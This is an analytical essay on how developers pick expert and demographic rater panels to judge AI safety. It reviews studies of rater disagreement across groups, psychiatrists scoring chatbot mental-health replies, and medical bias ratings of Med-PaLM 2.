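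The threshold causes a similar problem for candidates who score close to it. If the developer sets it at 85, seven candidates pass, but the cap of two per country allows only five of them to serve. The developer must then lower the threshold, exceed the cap or leave a seat empty. The candidate from D could have filled the seat but missed the threshold by one point, on a test with an error of more than three. Under the EU's regulation, a country with no qualified applicant loses its guaranteed seat, which settles such conflicts in advance.

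Critics of thresholds are more concerned about the exclusion of people who never come close to meeting them. In the EU's call, "equivalent experience" can replace a PhD, but nothing can replace proven scientific impact. A content moderator with ten years' experience of how people use software to harass one another would probably fail, as would a benefits claimant whom an algorithm had wrongly accused of fraud. Choosing a balanced panel from those who pass can't include them. Practical conditions narrow the field further. The Panel generally works in English and pays members only when they are appointed to a particular task, which is easier for someone with a university salary. Most members work in academia, although they probably would under any rule that required scientific impact.

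Defenders of a bar can reply that the people it excludes may still be heard. If three members request it, the Panel's chair can ask for a hearing with outside groups, and the conclusions must be published. A hearing may be enough when the Panel needs facts about a harm, but the outside groups have no vote. A bar is also easier to justify for factual questions than for value judgements, so a developer could set a different one for each seat, such as laboratory experience for a virologist and first-hand knowledge of the illness for a patient.

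### Testing for judgement

A threshold can also test how people reason instead of counting their degrees. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building AI judges that grade other models' answers as experts would. The team looks for people with "evaluative judgment", the ability to separate evidence from interpretation and to notice when a plausible answer rests on a hidden assumption. They favour people whose conclusions other professionals regularly challenge, such as analysts and investigators. Before joining, each candidate works through some cases that already have scores and some that are ambiguous. The team says it checks how carefully candidates reason, not whether they reach the expected answer.

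Once candidates meet the bar for expertise, the team chooses among them to get a mix of professions and schools of thought. For its first subject, AI answers about the news, it drew on journalists, lawyers, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts, and added a bipartisan advisory board. It wants this mix partly for credibility, since standards for political neutrality would be useless if people saw them as the work of one party.

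All five authors work for Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, although two also have university posts. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that expert judgement is "irreplaceable", and the study didn't compare the experts with a panel of ordinary people. In the main comparison, an AI judge built on the experts' standards agreed with the experts far more than two AI coding agents did, but the agents had to invent their own standards. On whether a cited source was poor, agreement was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge and 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The experts had defined what counted as a poor source, so a judge given their definitions was always likely to match them better.

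There is also less variety among the people who label answers. Many experts contributed to the standards through interviews, but in the tests two experts labelled each set of answers and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Two people can't represent the range of political views that the wider network is meant to cover. The EU's Scientific Panel also leaves detailed work to two or three people.

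Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different standards, and they plan to test this with a larger network. This possibility matters more for an AI judge than for a human panel, because the judge will apply one panel's standards to every answer it grades, and no new members will join to question those standards.

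## Do raters from different groups judge safety differently?

Researchers can check how much a panel's make-up matters by asking many people of different backgrounds to rate the same AI outputs. Most safety datasets don't allow this, because only three to five people rate each item. Google-led teams have built datasets with more raters per item. In these, groups differ on average, but a person's group poorly predicts how that person will rate an output.

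### Chatbot conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues started from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. For the first set, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories. For the second set, 93 people in India and 80 in the United States rated 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. The researchers concentrated on the first set.

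The American raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of content policy. A single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104, just over 60 per cent were safe, 33 per cent were unsafe and the rest were unsure.

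In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these answers to test whether members of a group agree with one another more than with everybody else. Their main measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the disagreement between pairs of raters divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Identical ratings give an alpha of 1, and random ones give about 0. If every rater flagged a third of the conversations at random, any two would disagree about 44 per cent of the time. If real raters who flag a third of the conversations disagree only 36 per cent of the time, alpha is 1 − 36/44, or about 0.18.

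The researchers calculate alpha within a group, then a matching figure for pairs of one member and one outsider. The group association index is the first divided by the second. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. An index above 1 means they agree more with one another, which suggests the group has a somewhat distinct view, and an index below 1 means they agree more with outsiders.

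Any small group of people will agree slightly more or less than average by chance. Ordinary significance tests assume independent data points, but these are not independent because each rater supplied 350 of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They keep each rater's answers fixed, shuffle the ages, genders and ethnicities among the raters, and recalculate the index for the resulting random group. They repeat this many times and call the real result significant if the shuffled index is more extreme in fewer than 5 per cent of shuffles.

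Suppose a panel of ten raters includes three members of one group, and only those three flag an output. There are 120 ways to assign three group labels among ten people, so if flags were unrelated to group, the chance of this exact match would be 1 in 120. If three flags fell at random on each of 350 outputs, about three outputs would show the same pattern. Researchers who test many groups face the same problem, so Prabhakaran and colleagues report which results survive a correction that limits the share of false alarms among their findings.

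| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes, after correction |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | Before correction only |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | Before correction only |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 | No |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 | No |
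| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | Before correction only |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Before correction only |

Neither age nor gender made a significant difference by itself. White men were the only group whose index remained significant after the correction. They marked conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, while the raters as a whole did so about twice as often. But the group had only nine people, and they didn't agree very closely. With an alpha of 0.218, two of them would disagree about roughly three conversations in ten.

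The nine Asian women agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, so a developer who reserves one seat for an Asian woman will learn little from her ratings about how other Asian women would judge safety.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the highest index on each trait to decide which traits to recruit for. For chatbot safety, they rank the combination of race and gender first and age last. The method somewhat favours traits with many groups, since one of ten small groups is more likely than one of two large ones to have a high index by luck.

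They also analysed D3, a set of 4,554 social media posts that about 4,300 people in eight world regions had rated for offensiveness. Here, both age and region mattered. Raters in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa had indexes between 1.22 and 1.36, all still significant after the correction. Raters from India and its neighbours agreed with one another hardly more than with outsiders, and the same was true of raters from China and its neighbours. Which traits divide people thus depends on what they are judging, so a developer can't assume that a finding about chatbots holds for social media posts.

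### Images and pools of five

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs, each made up of a written prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. Of these, 450 concern bias, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 637 raters. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

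The researchers gave priority to images that had caused disagreement among an earlier group of raters trained in a safety policy, so people probably disagree more about the images in DIVE than about ordinary ones.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the data, reports average scores for personal harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters had the highest average of the five ethnic groups, at 1.20, and white raters the lowest, at 0.77. The three age bands were within 0.01 of each other.

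These gaps are small compared with the differences between individual raters. A randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater with a probability of about 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the probability is 0.55. For the youngest raters compared with the oldest, it is 0.503, which is too small a difference to matter when choosing a panel, although it was statistically significant because there were almost 32,000 ratings.

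Black raters also had the most distinct shared view. Their group association index was 1.12, rising to 1.30 among Black millennials and 1.39 among the youngest Black raters, and all three remained significant after correction. Results for other groups differed between the two studies. White women agreed with outsiders more than with each other about chatbot conversations, but more with each other about images, with an index of 1.14. Neither result was significant after correction, and both may be partly due to chance.

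Rastogi and colleagues then simulated the usual commercial practice of averaging a few raters' scores. They put one group, such as South Asian raters, in one pool and everybody else in another. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from each pool and counted the image as unsafe for that pool if the average exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the two pools disagreed in at least half of the repetitions.

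Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black pools each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5 to 6 per cent) that the pool of all other raters passed. White pools passed 17 bias images that the pool of all other raters flagged. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Age made little difference on violent and explicit images.

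The 100 repetitions are less reassuring than they look, because each image had only about six usable ratings from any one ethnic group, out of about 32, and five ratings drawn from six are nearly the same five every time. Repeating the draw can't show whether six other South Asian raters would have flagged the same images. Six people chosen without regard to ethnicity would also flag some images that the rest passed, so the 24 to 28 should be compared with the number for such random sets. Until somebody makes that comparison, the simulation suggests that a pool drawn from one group would change some verdicts, mostly on bias, but how many is uncertain.

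### Group averages and individual raters

Two groups can differ on average even when group membership is a very weak predictor of any one member's judgement. If 40 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would flag an output, a study with 500 raters from each group would easily detect the gap, which is more than three times its standard error. But knowing a rater's group would not help anyone guess that rater's vote, because most raters in both groups would judge the output safe. Membership accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the votes. Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

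The same gap matters more when a whole panel comes from one group. A majority of five raters from the first group will choose "unsafe" about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 16 per cent for five from the second. So small panels drawn from different groups can reach different verdicts even though their members' opinions overlap heavily.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in ten sets of subjective ratings, such as ratings of toxicity, politeness and irony, is explained by the raters' backgrounds. All ten sets recorded basic traits like age and gender, and some also recorded attitudes or habits. Background explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variation. For comparison, background and attitudes together explained 72 per cent of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential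 election.

Some of the variation in the ratings comes from the texts, since some are plainly more toxic than others, but a selector cares only about how people differ over the same text. Once the differences between texts are removed, Hu and Collier's figures imply that background explains between about 1 and 15 per cent of the remaining variation. Their regression may miss some of background's influence because it adds up the effects of each trait and ignores combinations, such as race with gender. A share of the total can also hide differences on a few items. If a group judged 25 of 450 images very differently from everyone else and agreed about the rest, its effect on the overall figure would be tiny, but those 25 images might be the reason for recruiting its members.

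In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing people's backgrounds helps predict their ratings once their past ratings are known. They trained three kinds of model on 111,780 toxicity ratings of online comments by 5,002 Americans. The first had a separate component for each rater, which learned that person's habits. The second added components shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. The third had the same added components, but the researchers assigned raters to groups at random.

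Models given the raters' real groups were not significantly more accurate than models given random groups or none. For women, the accuracy scores out of 100 were 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that all their raters were American, that they tested one trait at a time, and that the comments were toxic in many ways. They expect that group information would help more if the comments attacked the raters' own groups.

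Knowing a rater's groups helps somewhat in predicting their ratings when no other information about them is available. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained models on the same collection of comments and measured how far each prediction was from the rater's actual score on a scale from 0 to 4. A model given no information about the rater was off by 0.90 on average. Adding the rater's groups cut the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's own past ratings as well cut it to 0.61.

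A developer that wants a range of opinions could ask candidates to rate a couple of dozen trial items and recruit people whose ratings differ. This selects directly for differences in judgment, whereas ethnicity and age predict them only weakly. But the developer could also use the trial to weed out strict raters, so an outsider should be able to see who was turned down and how they rated the items.

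Some group differences may exist but be too small to detect in the available data. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the 350 DICES conversations to test whether it agreed more with some groups of raters than others. For each of ten combinations of race and gender, they correlated GPT-4's scores with the share of the group that flagged each conversation. They then shuffled the raters' group labels 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations each time. All ten real correlations fell within the range that covered 99 per cent of the shuffled ones. The ranges were wide, so Movva and colleagues concluded that the dataset is too small to settle whether GPT-4 agrees more with some groups.

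The study found that raters' agreement with GPT-4 varied widely within groups. The standard deviation of individual raters' agreement was 0.107 across the whole pool and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten groups. If race and gender largely determined how much people agreed with the model, the spread within every group would be clearly smaller than the overall spread.

### Error or a real difference in harm

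How a developer should handle disagreement among raters depends on its cause. More raters or clearer instructions will help if the cause is carelessness, but if raters disagree because an output hurts some people and not others, averaging their scores hides the harm.

Some of the disagreement is certainly due to error. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who seemed inattentive, but say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes, poor task design and bad items. Their scoring also mixes different kinds of judgement. A rater who wrongly takes a true statement for misinformation and a rater who finds a joke hateful are both recorded as answering "unsafe", although only the first has made a factual mistake.

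Random slips aren't related to ethnicity or region, so a pattern that passes the permutation test probably isn't carelessness, though it could still be a shared mistake. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention a lack of training in one pool of raters, and if most of one group's raters came from that pool, their errors would look like a group perspective.

The two questions in DIVE help to tell these explanations apart. Raters can answer "How harmful do you find this?" insincerely, but they can hardly be wrong about it the way they can be wrong about a fact. Their answer to the other question, how harmful others would find the image, is a prediction. Black raters' average was 0.43 points above white raters' on the first question but only 0.20 above on the second. White raters thus seem to have known that many of these images would offend others more than themselves. This points to a real difference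 in how the images affect people, though the remaining gap may be partly due to white raters missing some of the offence. The same explanation fits earlier research, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which LGBTQ raters tended to find attacks on LGBTQ people more toxic than other raters did.

Raters' predictions about other people's feelings deserve less trust than their reports of their own. All the groups expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, with an average prediction of about 1.28 and an average personal score of about 0.96. Raters may have overestimated other people's sensitivity, or had in mind the people shown in the image rather than the average rater. One white woman wrote that a picture of Argentinians living in poverty might offend Argentinians, a guess that Argentinian raters could confirm or correct. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that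 such concern on others' behalf may have led some raters to overstate the harm.

On images about bias, the part of the disagreement that follows group lines looks more like a real difference in harm than error. Most disagreement doesn't follow group lines, and these studies can't show how much of it is noise. A developer could find out by asking raters about the same items again some weeks later. If they often change their answers, they were guessing. The developer could also tell raters a fact they may have missed, such as the meaning of a slang term, and let them answer again. Any disagreement that remains after both steps is likely to be about values or personal harm.

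### Combining the ratings

When raters work alone, a panel's membership can affect the verdict only through their ratings and the rule that combines them. In the panel of ten described earlier, three members of one group flag an output and seven members of another pass it. The table shows the verdict under each of four rules for this panel, and for a panel where one member of the smaller group and two of the larger flag the output.

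| Rule | All three flags from the smaller group | Flags from both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | Safe |
| Report the share of flags | 30 per cent unsafe | 30 per cent unsafe |
| Unsafe if every member of any one group flags it | Unsafe | Safe |
| Unsafe if any one rater flags it | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Only the group rule distinguishes the two cases. Under majority vote, the developer would have got the same verdict if it had filled all ten seats from the larger group.

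Reporting the share of raters who flag an output keeps more information than a majority vote does, and Aroyo and colleagues publish their ratings in this form. But a share of 30 per cent could mean mild disagreement throughout the panel or unanimous objection from one part of it, so the developer also needs the share for each group. The developer must still choose a cut-off. For a large panel deciding by majority, the cut-off is one half, and a gap between groups changes the verdict only if their averages fall on either side of it. If 40 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would flag an output, panels of 101 from either group will almost always pass it. If the figures are 55 and 45 per cent, the two panels will usually reach opposite verdicts. De Oliveira and Nisbett similarly found that mixing groups improves accuracy when their averages lie on opposite sides of the true value.

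The group rule protects a minority whose members agree, but it also causes false alarms. Suppose each rater flags harmless outputs at random 30 per cent of the time. All three members of a group will flag the same harmless output 2.7 per cent of the time. With ten such groups, at least one would be unanimous on about 24 per cent of harmless outputs, and the developer would block them all. Requiring unanimity also lets a group of one block any output, while a group of twenty could almost never block one. And the rule can only make a panel stricter. The white men in DICES agreed with one another largely in rating conversations safe, and that agreement would never change a verdict.

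The case for the group rule is therefore strongest when the output is about the group and its members are the people likely to be hurt. For example, an insult to a religious minority should be judged by a different rule from bad tax advice.

### Juries with reserved seats

Gordon and colleagues built their prediction model to let developers make this choice openly. With jury learning, a developer specifies a jury of twelve by background, for example six women and six men, with three of the twelve Black. The computer randomly picks people who fit the description from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and takes a majority vote or, for graded scores, an average. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median jury's verdict and how often the juries differed.

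A developer can vary the jury with the comment, for example by filling six seats the same way every time and reserving the other six for women when a comment is about sexual harassment, or for Black raters when it is about racism. The method can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of jurors.

Ordinary training hides the choice of whose judgments a classifier follows. A classifier trained to imitate the typical rater predicted Black raters' scores with an average error of 1.12 points and Asian raters' scores with an average error of 0.83. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

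The researchers then asked 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design juries. The 16 designs they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original pool of raters. The juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 14 per cent of comments. The change of jurors accounts for only part of that difference, because the standard classifier also predicts ratings in a different way. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the original pool, using the same model for both, would isolate the effect of membership.

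Reserving seats for the people a comment targets has a fairly weak effect as long as the jury decides by majority. Suppose 90 per cent of the targeted group would flag the comment, and 30 per cent of everyone else would. A jury of twelve with one targeted member will produce 4.2 flags on average, and a jury with four will produce 6, one short of a majority. The targeted group needs about half the seats before the average jury flags the comment.

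The jurors are also model predictions rather than real people, and most of the raters behind them had rated only about 20 comments each, all by 2022. Taking the median of many juries protects against odd predictions for a few jurors, but not against an error that the model makes about a whole group. New slang could cause such an error, because none of the raters in the dataset has rated it.

Someone must also choose the jury. The moderators in the study chose more varied juries than the original pool, but a company that wanted fewer flags could use the same tool to choose a lenient one. Publishing the jury's composition would let outsiders object to it, which they can't do when a majority vote has already determined whose ratings count.

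## Do experts agree with one another and with the people affected?

Choosing a panel by expertise is simplest when experts agree. If any qualified psychiatrist would give a chatbot's reply about the same score, for example, a developer can hire whoever is available. When experts disagree, the developer's choice of panelists partly determines the result.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this on mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and other problems at three levels of severity. Some users stated their problem outright and others only hinted at it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, giving 360 replies.

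Three certified psychiatrists rated the replies without knowing which model had written them. All had trained in the United States, but the researchers chose them to differ in specialty, theoretical outlook and the patients they treat. In a 90-minute session together, they went through the scales, practised on examples and discussed their differences. Each then scored every reply alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors.

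The researchers mainly measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. Under a common guideline, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, and 0.60 or more is good. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which Prabhakaran and colleagues used for chatbot raters. Alpha is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance.

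| Factor | Average scores of raters A, B and C | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
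| Empathy and validation | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

A single psychiatrist's score was unreliable on every factor. Averaging the scores of all three raised reliability to "fair" on six factors and to "good" on none. The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and referred people to professionals, and next least about the two factors concerning harm.

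In the researchers' figures, the psychiatrists disagreed marginally more over replies about hallucinations than over those about suicide and self-harm, although the researchers say suicide and self-harm divided them most. Disagreement is measured here as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Replies about suicide averaged 0.60, and those about attention deficit disorder, the topic with least disagreement, averaged 0.46. That gap is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

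### What a low intraclass correlation shows

For a single rater, the intraclass correlation is

*V*(replies) / (*V*(replies) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest)).

Each *V* is a variance. The first measures how much the raters' shared view varies from reply to reply, and the second measures how much the raters differ in overall strictness. The third covers everything else, including mistakes and disagreements about particular replies. A low result can therefore have several causes.

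Experts can disagree because some are consistently stricter than others. Suppose two psychiatrists score three replies 3, 4 and 5, and a third scores them 1, 2 and 3. All three rank the replies identically, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.43. This difference in strictness matters to a developer deciding whether a reply is good enough to release, but much less to one who only wants to know which of two replies is better.

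Differences in strictness explain much of the result on boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. A constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, they disagree on every reply, whereas two scores drawn at random from all their scores would differ only about half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, although neither rater has ranked any reply above another. The negative alpha therefore need not be a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is slightly positive, so apart from the gaps in strictness, the psychiatrists leaned towards the same ranking.

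Another cause of low agreement scores is a lack of variety in the replies. Suppose the raters' errors and disagreements have a variance of 0.4 and the variance between replies is only 0.1. The intraclass correlation is then 0.2. If the developer adds some terrible replies that raise the variance between replies to 1.2, the correlation rises to 0.75, even though the raters are the same and equally careful. All three psychiatrists' averages on the two harm factors lay between 3.9 and 4.8, and a 4 for severity means that a reply could cause mild discomfort or wasted time at worst. They mostly thought the replies fairly harmless, so there was little difference between replies for them to agree on.

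A panel of three can also show little about psychiatrists in general. The overall figure of 0.269 has a narrow margin of error, from 0.245 to 0.293, because there were so many replies, but another trio might have agreed much more or much less. A random panel of three would include exactly one person who shared Rater C's view of disclaimers 24 per cent of the time if one psychiatrist in ten held that view, and 38 per cent of the time if half did. So the panel can hardly show whether the view is rare or common. The researchers call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with different experts.

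### Why the psychiatrists differed

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't, even if they offered little help. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek treatment, so B counted a safe reply as a failure if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. Rater C wanted replies to take account of the user's culture and circumstances. C also gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to.

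Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they took three legitimate approaches to psychiatry, and that more training would not remove the disagreement. To agree, one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical philosophy, and long discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement.

This account fits boundaries and empathy, where the raters' averages were far apart. It fits active listening less well, because the averages there differed by at most 0.4 points, so most of the disagreement must concern particular replies. Some of that disagreement may be carelessness, but nobody scored the same reply twice, so the researchers couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. The interviews also came after the scoring, when people can usually find a coherent reason for what they did.

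Part of the dispute over boundaries may come from the wording of the scale. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", and a score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Rater A treated such replies as adequate and Rater C did not. The researchers could have asked separately whether a reply says it comes from an AI, which any careful reader can judge, and whether it should, which is where A and C disagree.

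The researchers also say Rater C saw the replies as more dangerous than the other raters did. But on their published scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's average severity score of 4.73 makes C the least worried of the three. Unless the psychiatrists used the scale the other way round, C was lenient about danger, though strict about manners. A developer who recruited C as the cautious member of a panel would have misjudged what C adds to it.

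### Agreement and accuracy

Psychiatrists disagree about patients as well as chatbots. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual, in which agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Unlike the three raters, who had a few lines of text, those clinicians had met the patient.

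Disagreement matters less where somebody can check the answer, as with attack code. Rater B told the interviewers that there is "no blood test for a good response" from a chatbot. A developer therefore can't score psychiatrists against known answers, as Cooke scores his experts.

Agreement is a poor substitute for checking the answers, even where checking is possible. The ice-sheet experts tended to err together, and medical raters have also made shared errors.

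### The same medical answers, three kinds of rater

In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked 11 physicians, nine health equity specialists and 262 American consumers without medical training to look for bias in the answers of Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. Health equity specialists study avoidable differences in health between groups, and five of the nine also had medical training. Bias included stereotypes, advice that was wrong for some groups, and a failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

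Physicians, equity specialists and consumers rated answers to the same 240 questions, of which 100 came from a set designed to provoke biased answers. Physicians reported bias in 7.8 per cent of their ratings and equity specialists in 22.0 per cent. When the researchers took the majority vote on each answer, consumers reported bias more often than either expert group. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones.

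The gap between the expert groups depended on the type of question. Across the researchers' seven sets of provocative questions, physicians reported bias in 14.1 per cent of answers and equity specialists in 12.6 per cent, but this difference was not reliable. On ordinary health questions, physicians reported more bias than the specialists did.

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), the preprint of the same study, reports an alpha for whether an answer was biased of 0.090 among physicians, 0.121 among equity specialists and 0.024 among consumers. The preprint and the published article both warn that alpha can be low even when people give the same answer most of the time. Physicians flagged 7.8 per cent of answers, and two physicians flagging at random at that rate would agree about 86 per cent of the time. An alpha of 0.09 means that they actually agreed about 87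 per cent of the time.

Most of those matching verdicts were "no bias". The same figures imply that when one physician flagged an answer, another would flag it only about one time in six. For equity specialists the chance was a little under one in three. Consumers flagged bias more often, but their alpha was close to zero, so one consumer's objection to an answer was almost no help in predicting whether another would object. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may bring a wider range of experience, or may report bias out of caution when they lack the knowledge to judge. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

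The equity specialists' knowledge made a clearer difference when raters compared Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor on ordinary health questions. Physicians found the new model less biased in 2.9 per cent of comparisons, more biased in 1.1 per cent and no different in the rest. Equity specialists found it less biased in 19.3 per cent and more biased in 2.0 per cent. A developer that consulted only physicians would have concluded that the new model was hardly less biased. On the mixed set of 240 questions, the specialists also agreed with one another more than the physicians did about which of two answers was more biased (alpha of 0.248 against 0.008).

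Both groups of experts missed errors that they could have caught by checking a reference book. Five physicians and five equity specialists rated the answers to nine questions based on known racial myths in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false claim about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, and only one rater in each group flagged it. Most raters also passed answers that recommended an older, race-adjusted formula for kidney function over the newer, unadjusted formula that is now recommended. The median expert spent about a minute on each item, so tiredness or haste may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a second panel of the same size and kind might well have missed the same errors.

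### AI experts and the American public

AI experts also differ from the public in their views of AI as a whole. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, both from the second half of 2024.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
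| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned that AI will reduce connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

Majorities of both AI experts and the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A panel of AI experts might reflect the public's concern about bias quite well, but it would be more likely to underrate the public's worry about loneliness, which is directly relevant to how a chatbot should treat a user who has become attached to it.

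The survey doesn't show which group is right. The forecast about jobs can eventually be checked against what happens, but how much a loss of human contact matters is a question of values. The experts also have more to gain, since three-quarters of them expect AI to benefit them personally.

A selector who treats publication as proof of expertise would get a pool like Pew Research Center's sample. Pew listed the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which ranged from technical research meetings to events on business, ethics and government. It emailed 7,933 of them, and about one in eight completed the survey. Too few Black or Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their views separately, which it says reflects the make-up of the field. There were also too few experts from government and nonprofits to report separately. Judging by Pew's figures for each sex, roughly three-quarters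 of the respondents were men.

Some 63 per cent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of female experts. If half the experts had been women, the overall share would have fallen from 56 per cent to about 50. Only 17 per cent of the public expected a positive effect, so most of the gap between experts and the public would remain even on a panel with equal numbers of men and women. Experts' trust in companies also varied by employer, with 60 per cent of university experts having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those who worked for companies.

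### More experts, several schools or a split verdict

A developer whose experts disagree can hire more of them and average their scores. If other psychiatrists resemble these three, the average would reach an intraclass correlation of 0.75 with 8 raters for active listening, 14 for severity of harm and 32 for boundaries. Such an average is stable, but it may not mean anything. When Rater A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. On the psychiatrists' scale, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither rater judged it that way.

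The average also depends on how many experts of each school the developer recruits. If strict members give a 2 and lenient members a 4, a panel of ten with three strict members averages 3.4, and one with seven averages 2.6. A developer that knew its candidates' views could pick members to get the average it wanted. Recruiting from several schools prevents this only if somebody decides in advance which schools count and how many seats each one gets, and no survey of psychiatrists' views on chatbot disclaimers gives the right proportions.

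Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement visible. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that developers publish scores separately for each approach and report how closely raters agreed on each factor. Where agreement is adequate, developers can average the scores as usual. Where experts disagree about a reply, a person should review it or the system should behave more cautiously. Staff at a crisis hotline know who their users are and could give more weight to experts whose approach suits them, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user is curious or desperate.

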